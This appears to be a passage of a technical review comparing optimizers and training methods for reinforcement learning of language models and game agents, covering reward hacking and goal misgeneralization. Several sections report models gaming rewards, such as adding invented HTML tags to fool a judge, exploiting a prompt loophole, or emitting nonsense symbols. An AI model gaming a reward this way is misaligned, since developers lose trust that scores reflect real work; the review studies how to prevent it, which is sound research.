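$f_p$ raises every strength while preserving their order. $f_s$ has no linear term, so it pushes small strengths towards 0 but leaves a strength of 1 unchanged. The table shows the results of five Muon iterations and of a Pion update with two rounds of $f_p$ followed by three of $f_s$.

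| Scaled strength in the gradient | After Muon | After Pion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | less than 0.001 |

With these settings, Pion mostly removes patterns whose scaled strength is below about 0.3. The squares of the scaled strengths add up to 1, so at most 11 patterns per matrix can start above that level. Pion would therefore discard useful information if the signal were spread over many weak patterns.

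In the RLVR experiments, Pion learned faster than AdamW in all eight combinations, but only when it was applied separately to each attention head, a part of a transformer layer that selects which earlier tokens to use. When Fan and colleagues applied Pion to whole matrices, it did worse than AdamW. Applying Muon to each head separately did not fix its poor performance. They also tested a reversed filter that strengthens weak patterns and suppresses strong ones, and accuracy did not rise above its starting level. This supports their view that the strong patterns in the gradient carry most of the useful signal. It does not conflict with the result of Zhu and colleagues, which concerns strong patterns in the weights.

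Noise alone is unlikely to explain why Muon fails on these mathematics problems and succeeds on ALFWorld, because ALFWorld gradients also look noisy. Ruan and colleagues compared each update with the gradient from the next batch in a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, and the similarity was only about 0.01 with either AdamW or Muon. The two studies used different models, tasks and training settings. Step size may also matter, since AdamW's success rate on ALFWorld fell to zero at ten times its usual step size. Comparing Muon and Pion at a range of step sizes on both tasks would help to separate the effects of noise from those of overly large steps.

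### Coding agents and recommendations

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*) trained MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in software repositories. They used one attempt per bug and gave a reward of 1 if the final patch passed all the required tests. They updated the models while other attempts were still running, so some of the data came from slightly outdated policies.

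Several Adam configurations improved and then declined, while the complete Muon recipe kept improving. But that recipe also changed how the algorithm computed and limited advantages, and added penalties for long responses and tool errors, so the comparison between Muon and Adam with the same basic algorithm is better evidence of the optimizer's effect.

The evidence is too weak to support the paper's title. The curves show selected runs, generally the longest available for each configuration, and they measure success during training, with no separate test set. The paper doesn't report learning rates or a control for update size. The declines suggest a stability problem with Adam in this setting, but a lower learning rate might have prevented them.

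Shan, Cai and colleagues (*MuonRec*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to recommend products, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and tried Adam and Muon at each stage. The table shows NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the product a user chose next appears nearer the top of a list of ten.

| Supervised stage | GRPO stage | Industrial products | Office products |
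|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | 0.1048 | 0.1192 |
| Adam | Muon | 0.1045 | 0.1176 |
| Muon | Adam | 0.1083 | 0.1225 |
| Muon | Muon | 0.1092 | 0.1231 |

Changing the optimizer changed the score by at most 1.4% in the GRPO stage, compared with about 3% to 5% in the supervised stage. Muon in the GRPO stage helped slightly after Muon in the supervised stage and hurt slightly after Adam. Shan and colleagues suggest that switching optimizers late disrupts training because the model has little time to adapt. They do not report variation between seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise. In all four comparisons, total training was 330 steps shorter with Muon in the GRPO stage, which is further evidence that the optimizer affects training speed.

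### Similar scores, but little evidence about behaviour

Like the game and robot studies, these experiments mostly measured success, but equally successful models can behave differently. Some also compared weights, but a large change in the weights may barely affect what a model writes. None of the five papers examined whether the choice of optimizer affects how a model solves problems or how often it exploits flaws in tests.

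Coding agents would be a good place to look for exploitation, because a patch can pass the required tests without properly fixing the bug. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* counts such a patch as a success during training, so Muon's success curve would rise whether the agent was learning to repair software or finding loopholes faster.

A few measurements come closer to describing behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues' coding results distinguish how reliably a model solved problems from the range of problems it could solve. Ruan and colleagues tracked the randomness of the agents' answers and their success in six categories of household task, and found that Muon's gains extended to more than one category. But as with the Craftax agents, most of these differences could simply reflect how far each agent had progressed.

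Fan and colleagues' robot control experiments did test models in new situations, although they used supervised training on demonstrations. One group of models performed simulated tasks first in their standard form, then with changes such as different lighting, camera positions or wording of the instructions.

| Optimizer | Success on standard tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 64.6% |
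| Muon | 93.7% | 72.3% |
| Pion | 96.4% | 75.9% |

Pion did best on the changed tasks, but it was already ahead on the standard ones. AdamW's success rate fell the least, by 15 percentage points compared with 20 for Pion and 21 for Muon. These results do not show that any optimizer produced a policy that copes better with change than would be expected from its success rate on the standard tasks.

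The four 3-billion-parameter ALFWorld agents would be a better starting point because their success rates late in training are all between 93% and 94.5%. Researchers could train several seeds of each, give them all the same unfamiliar tasks, and compare what they do and where they fail.

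## Flat optima, evolution strategies and reward hacking

When a reward has a flaw, a policy that does the task properly and one that exploits the flaw may both score well. Developers usually respond by repairing the reward or by penalising the model for drifting from its starting policy. Several groups have instead kept the same reward and changed how training updates the weights. If that alone changes whether a model exploits the flaw, the update rule helps determine which policy the model learns.

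Most of this work starts from the idea that exploits are fragile. An answer that fools a grader with strange formatting may stop working after a small change, whereas a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. If exploits are fragile in this way, they would tend to be sharp optima, where a small change greatly reduces the reward, and a method that favours flat optima would avoid some of them.

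### A narrow peak and a broad one

Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and its expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = e^{-\theta^2/2} + 1.5\,e^{-50(\theta-4)^2}.$$

The reward has a broad peak of height 1 at $\theta = 0$, where the agent does the task properly, and a narrow peak of height 1.5 at $\theta = 4$, where it exploits a flaw. Plain gradient ascent from $\theta = 3.7$ climbs the narrow peak.

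Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for steep slopes, so training maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of the penalty, not a discount factor. With one parameter, the gradient of this objective is $J'(1 - 2\gamma J'')$. If $\gamma = 0.01$, the bracket turns negative wherever $J''$ exceeds 50, which happens on the lower slopes of the narrow peak. An agent that starts at 3.7 now stops at about 3.78, where its reward is only 0.13. The broad peak never curves that sharply, so the agent can still climb it.

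The penalty doesn't remove the narrow peak, because the gradient is zero at the summit and so the penalty is too. An agent that starts within about 0.13 of the summit still reaches it. Gradient regularization therefore affects which optimum training reaches without moving the optima.

For a network with billions of weights, computing the exact gradient of the penalty is expensive. The method approximates it by comparing two ordinary gradients. Let $L = -J$ be the loss and $g$ its gradient. The method takes a small trial step to a slightly worse point and computes the gradient there, $g' = \nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon g)$. Then it updates the weights by

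$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[g + \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}\right].$$

The fraction estimates how fast the gradient changes along its own direction, and this rate is proportional to the gradient of the penalty. When $\gamma = 2\varepsilon$, the bracket is $g'$. The method is then close to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also favours flat optima and updates the weights with a gradient from a slightly worse point.

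### From a flat optimum to a more accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward used in training. A proxy can be accurate for a model's answers at the start of training but inaccurate for its later ones. They aim to keep the model in regions where the proxy stays accurate.

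Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a_1$ to $a_0$ is $s(R(a_1) - R(a_0))$, where $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A proxy has a high Bradley–Terry loss when it assigns low probability to the preferences people express. Training can't penalise this loss directly, because that would require new human comparisons for every version of the model. They argue that the length of the policy gradient can be used as a substitute for the loss.

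Their argument begins with the known result that gradient regularization favours flat optima in the space of weights. The next step connects weights to actions. Lee and Yoon (2025) had studied this connection for policies whose reward is constant in a ball around the optimum, and Ackermann and colleagues let the reward fall by up to $\hat L$ within the ball. Suppose that weight changes of the allowed size can shift the policy's average action by a distance $D$. Shifting it that far costs at most $\hat L$, so the proxy's average slope over that distance is at most $\hat L/D$. They show that the slope at the average action itself is at most

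$$\frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert,$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the proxy's slope can change and $Z$ is the random noise in the policy's actions. A gentle slope makes it unlikely that the policy produces two similar actions with very different proxy rewards.

The last step connects such pairs to errors in the proxy. Assume that the true reward changes by at most $M\delta$ between actions a distance $\delta$ apart. If the proxy changes by more than a larger amount $K$, it must be wrong about at least one of the two. When a share $P$ of the pairs that the policy samples are like this, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

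$$2\,\big(s(K) - s(M\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

For example, if $M\delta = 0.1$, $K = 3$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.037. A proxy that assigned a probability of 50% to each option in every pair would have a loss of 0.69, so the guaranteed effect can be small.

The proof covers policies that add Gaussian noise to a continuous action, and it assumes a smooth true reward. Language models choose discrete tokens, and the distance between two answers is hard to define. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning, but they concede that the true reward would not be smooth in a mathematics task that rewards only a single correct answer in a specified format.

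Although steep slopes in the proxy imply errors, a gentle slope does not mean the proxy is accurate. If the proxy gives a high score to a whole region of bad answers, a policy in that region can be at a flat optimum, and gradient regularization could lead the model there. Ackermann and colleagues mention this risk but say they did not see it in their experiments.

### Resetting the reference policy

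Ackermann and colleagues first tested the connection between flatness and accuracy with Reference Resets. The usual KL penalty keeps the starting policy as its reference throughout training, but Reference Resets replace that reference with the current policy at regular intervals.

They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the "true" judge and a separately trained one as the proxy. In a run with Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, the gradient norm rose after each reset, then fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss fell with the gradient norm. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

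| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with Reference Resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

When Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with weaker fixed penalties, none matched the resets. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that resets just weaken the penalty, although the two are equivalent in theory. With penalty strength $\beta$ and starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$. Using that policy as the new reference and optimizing again gives $\pi_0 e^{2R/\beta}$, the same policy as a single round with half the penalty. In general, $i$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$.

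Two procedures with the same ideal solution therefore produced different models, which supports the claim that the route of training affects what a model learns. Flatness may explain the difference, but it could also arise because neither procedure reaches that solution in practice, or because resets take many more gradient steps.

### Reward models, rules and judges

Explicit gradient regularization is a more direct test. Ackermann and colleagues computed $g$ and $g'$ from the same sampled answers, which saves time and means the extra gradient adds no new experience. In one setup, the regularization raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

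They trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of proxy. The first was a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final answers. The second was a set of rules that rewarded correct answers and correct formatting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the win rate against reference answers for the reward model and the test accuracy for the other two, in percent.

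| Training | Reward model, 3B | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 44.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Reward hacking is clearest with the judge. Without regularization, the models learned to raise its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while their accuracy peaked early and then fell. The larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The gradient norm grew as the hacking began. With gradient regularization, a model trained with the same judge and instructions solved two thirds of the problems.

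The smaller GSM8K models had three seeds per setting, and the gaps with the judge are much larger than the variation between seeds. In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training, so the advantage there is unlikely to come only from preventing a late collapse. They repeated the whole process for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three reward models. Gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak, and Reference Resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

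The rule-based results are weaker evidence about hacking. Without regularization, the models focused too much on the formatting part of the reward, which is easier to learn than the mathematics part, but neither part contains a loophole. Ackermann and colleagues also describe a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, as a kind of hacking because the model improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group, but it also fell from 76.2% to 73.9% on questions that the starting model solved 68% of the time. Unstable training could produce that pattern without the model exploiting the reward, so this result fits the view that the update rule mainly affects stability.

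### When the exploit is not fragile

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested gradient regularization on a different flaw. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They then measured its true reward on versions without the loophole.

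With ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps. Gradient regularization and SAM delayed the exploit only slightly. The table shows the true reward at its highest point and after one and two passes through the data.

| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
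| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

A plausible explanation is that this exploit, a loophole in the prompt, works every time, however the model words the rest of its answer, whereas invented HTML tags may fool a judge only in certain combinations. In the two-peak example, the flawed peak would then be as broad as the proper one, so a penalty on steep slopes would not keep the agent away from it. Deng and colleagues may also have used too weak a penalty, since they don't report its strength.

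Their own method, projection, restricts the direction of updates. They first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and split the resulting change to each weight matrix into patterns, as in the description of Muon. The strongest output patterns form the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$U \Lambda U^\top G,$$

where $\Lambda$ weights each pattern by its share of the total strength. A change to the layer's outputs that lies outside these trusted directions disappears from the update.

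The idea came from comparing two training runs, one with reward hacking and one without. Deng and colleagues measured how closely the strongest direction of the weight change at step 20 matched the one at step 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 across most types of weight matrix in the run without hacking. It was about 0.2 lower in the run with hacking, and below 0.1 in some individual layers. This is a correlation, and a model that learns any new behaviour halfway through training might change direction too.

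With a single trusted direction, the model's proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. However, the method uses clean examples of proper solutions, which the other methods lack. It also discards most of the gradient, which could slow the learning of anything new, including the exploit. Projecting onto a random set of directions with the same step size would help separate these effects. Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole.

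### Averaging over perturbed weights

Evolution strategies favour flat optima without any penalty, because they score a policy by the average reward of randomly altered copies. For small noise of size $\sigma$ in every weight, this average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] \approx J(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 J(\theta).$$

The trace adds up the curvature of $J$ over all the weights. At a maximum no direction curves upwards, so sharper peaks lose more.

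In the two-peak example, averaging with $\sigma = 0.3$ lowers the proper peak from 1 to 0.96 and the flawed one from 1.5 to 0.47. The proper peak becomes the higher one once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.11. Unlike gradient regularization, averaging changes which policy is best. But with $\sigma = 0.3$, the narrow, flawed peak is still a local optimum of the average, so an agent that starts at its summit stays there.

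Qiu and colleagues cite earlier evidence from small networks. Joel Lehman and others (2018) compared evolution strategies with a method that estimates the gradient for a single network by making tiny changes to its weights. The networks trained with evolution strategies kept more of their reward when the experimenters perturbed their weights after training.

### Short answers and nonsense symbols

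Qiu and colleagues tested whether this protects against reward hacking by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B to give concise answers. The reward depended on the answer's length but not on whether it was right. They ran GRPO and evolution strategies for 1,000 iterations with four seeds per setting. The table shows the mean reward and the KL divergence from the starting model, each with its standard deviation.

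| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

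With no KL penalty or a very small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies earned as much reward without doing so, although they had no KL penalty. Their results also varied much less between seeds.

The experiment was very small, with two training prompts ("Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly) and eight similar evaluation prompts. A modest KL penalty was enough to stop the hacking with GRPO. The averages for GRPO without a penalty leave out the runs that hacked, so they don't show how much reward the exploit earned. If it earned little more than an ordinary short answer, it was easy to avoid.

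Besides flatness, the difference could also come from how each method chooses tokens. During training with evolution strategies, each altered copy of the model decodes greedily, always choosing the most likely token, while GRPO samples tokens at random. Suppose the model begins an answer with a meaningless symbol once in 1,000 attempts. With 30 answers to each of two prompts over 1,000 iterations, GRPO would sample that symbol about 60 times even if its probability never changed, and each rewarded sample would make it more likely. An altered copy produces the symbol only if the noise in its weights makes it the top choice. Qiu and colleagues themselves suggest that random choices at every token make it easier to stumble on an exploit.

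### How strong were the reinforcement learning baselines?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies learn better than reinforcement learning. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution strategies brought Qwen-2.5-3B to 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the better of two GRPO settings in the original comparison. All the methods evaluated the same number of answers.

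The February 2026 version of the paper added runs with VERL, a widely used reinforcement learning library. In these runs, Dr.GRPO, a variant that leaves out some of GRPO's normalisation, reached 43.8% on the same model. More than a third of the original gap therefore came from the choice of GRPO implementation. Evolution strategies still led on all seven models, using the same settings for each. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for the older implementations, but the VERL runs appear to have used standard settings.

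Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the same evolution strategies code but doing their own GRPO runs in VERL. The table shows Countdown accuracy for the two models that both studies used.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | Best GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
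| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On Llama, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's accuracy more than doubled. Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy during training, but this raises the scores of both methods, so it is unlikely to explain a change in GRPO alone. The original GRPO baseline for Llama was probably weak. On three other sets of mathematics problems, GRPO was ahead in five of six comparisons, usually by 3 to 4 points on Qwen and less on Llama.

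In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned both methods on Qwen3-4B and compared them on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 iterations, evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 iterations, they led on three of the four tasks but trailed by 6.8 points on chemistry. Together, the studies suggest that the two methods reach similar accuracy and that the large early gap depended on the baseline.

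### Equal accuracy, different weights

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ far more in their weights than in their scores. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights of Qwen3-4B a total distance of 87.3 on Countdown, while GRPO moved them 1.0. After training on all four tasks in sequence, the distances were 173.0 and 1.8. Abdi and colleagues found an even larger ratio in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the weights drifted about 1,000 times as far with evolution strategies as with GRPO after 500 iterations.

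Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. At each step, the method averages $N$ random noise vectors, each multiplied by a normalised reward. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the reward, so in those directions the rewards carry no information and the average is itself random noise. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step then adds a variance of about $\alpha^2/N$ to every weight. Over $T$ steps and $d$ weights, the expected squared distance is

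$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $N = 30$ and about 4 billion weights, the predicted distance is 86.6, and for 400 steps it is 173.2. Both predictions are within 1% of the measured distances, so nearly all the movement is noise, and the part that improves the task is far too small to show up in the total.

This explains how two models can be equally accurate and so far apart. Hoy and colleagues found that the two methods changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001. When they blended the two models' weights in different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' accuracies. The models lie in one broad region where most weight changes don't affect performance on the trained task, rather than at separate peaks.

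### Flat for one task, but not for others

The same movements can affect tasks that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

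Hoy and colleagues found a smaller and more mixed effect. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, evolution strategies raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. With 300 iterations per task, models trained with evolution strategies forgot much of what they had learned on earlier tasks, but with 100 they usually forgot less.

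The training settings may explain why duration matters. Hoy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half of $\sigma$, so the drift after $T$ steps is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T/N}$ times the length of one random perturbation, or 0.9 times after 100 steps and 1.6 times after 300. Training evaluates the model on Countdown under perturbations of this size, but not on general knowledge, so a drift of similar length does little harm to Countdown performance. Drifting across a flat optimum preserves the behaviour that the reward measures, but the model may lose other abilities.

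The forgetting results cast doubt on Qiu and colleagues' expectation that evolution strategies would preserve a model's ethical guardrails because this method is less prone to reward hacking. A guardrail that the training reward doesn't measure is no better protected than knowledge of history, though none of these studies tested guardrails directly.

Hoy and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain GRPO's smaller drift. They also measured how much each training stage changed the model's answers on other tasks, relative to the change on the current task. This ratio averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, but with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 over only three seeds, the difference is uncertain.

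### Separating the update rule from exploration

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the optimizer's effect. Evolution strategies explore by changing weights and maximise the average reward of the altered copies, while GRPO explores by sampling tokens and maximises the average reward of a single policy. Evolution strategies also don't use the policy gradient that SGD, Adam and Muon share.

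The large drift comes from how evolution strategies estimate an improvement, not from the rule for applying it. The squared distance is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of copies in the population at each step, so matching GRPO's distance of about 1 would take roughly 225,000 copies instead of 30. A smaller learning rate would also reduce the noise, but it would shrink the useful part of each step too.

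Gradient regularization is better evidence about the update rule, because at every step it uses the same answers and the same reward as ordinary training. Its success against a judge suggests that the update rule can affect whether a model learns a fragile exploit, but its failure against the loophole suggests that this influence disappears when the exploit is easy to find and works reliably. Neither result shows whether SGD, Adam and Muon differ in how often they lead to hacking, since none of them explicitly penalizes large gradients.

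Exploring in weight space may also affect which solutions a model can find. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* claims in its title that evolution strategies give broader reasoning coverage than GRPO. If so, the two methods produce models that differ in which problems they can solve, as well as in how often they succeed.

Two changes to the conciseness experiment would help to show whether flatness or exploration explains why evolution strategies avoided reward hacking. The first is to have the altered copies sample their tokens instead of decoding greedily, so that evolution strategies would come across rare symbols as often as GRPO does, while still averaging over weights. If hacking then appeared, greedy decoding had been preventing it. The second is to compute ordinary policy gradients at many randomly altered weights and average them. This keeps GRPO's way of exploring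 but favours flat optima, so if it prevented the nonsense answers without a KL penalty, flatness would be the better explanation.

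## Which goal an agent learns when the reward does not decide it

In goal misgeneralization, two goals earn the same or almost the same return in training, and the agent learns the wrong one, as when the robot goes to the red door instead of the mailroom. The reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns, so something else in the training process must, and the optimizer is one candidate.

### Coins, walls and keys

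Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. They generated 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, and trained the agent for 200 million steps using PPO with Adam. It learned to reach the end of the levels competently. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

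An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens with an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin influenced its behavior somewhat. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether "move right" was a good description of what the agent had learned. PPO's critic predicted the highest returns at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its predictions. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic responded to different cues, even though they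 shared most of their network and learned from the same episodes with the same optimizer.

In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

### Shorter episodes, different behaviour later

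In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) changed the goal an agent learned by changing only the length of its training episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. It can also pick up shields. If a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

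Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely encountered an environment without them. In the test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

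The short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agent got rewards for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields reduced the reward so little in those episodes that training barely discouraged it. According to Shah and colleagues, when several policies score well, which one the agent learns depends on the model's biases and on random effects such as its starting weights.

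### Over 1,000 agents and a yellow line

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested how much the random effects matter by training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another task from Langosco and colleagues. In the original task, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

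Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the game shrinks each original image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut the training time from about 40 GPU hours per agent to 40 minutes.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line for 10 million steps each, varying only the random seed. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

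| Choice in the test | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others the gem, mostly with their skill intact |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost their skill |

With the green line, changing the seed could therefore reverse an agent's preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this to how computers store colour. An image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. A green line does not show up in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects, and may choose the line because of its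 shape.

They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents' choices in this test explained 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so the choice of channel does not fully explain the agents' preferences.

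Finally, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers say such outliers occur about once in 500 agents. But they searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so some agent was likely to stand out on at least one. The one-in-500 rate applies to a particular oddity, and the share of agents with any oddity could be higher.

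The seed determined both the starting weights and the mazes used in training, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered more.

### How large an optimizer effect would have to be

These results show that agents' goals can vary by chance, and any effect of the optimizer has to be distinguished from that variation. Suppose half of all agents trained with Adam prefer the green line to the red one, and an experimenter trains five agents with Adam and five with Muon. Even if the optimizer makes no difference, the number of agents that prefer green will differ between the two groups by three or more, such as four against one, in about 11% of such experiments.

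To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 70%, the experimenter would need about 90 agents per optimizer. That would take around 120 GPU hours in the simplified maze, which is feasible. The optimizer comparisons on games and simulated robots used three to ten seeds per setting, which may be enough to compare average returns but is far too few to compare learned goals.

Rare behaviour is even harder to compare. If one agent in 500 learns an unusual goal, five runs have a 1% chance of including such an agent, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 runs.

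### Language models rely on features that are easy to detect

Random seeds don't explain every preference an agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) partly predicted what a language model would rely on after reinforcement learning by examining the model beforehand.

They used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a certain target feature and negative text if it did not. In most training prompts, a second, spurious feature was present whenever the target was. In one task, for example, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious one was the word "review" after the rating. A model could earn the full reward by using either feature.

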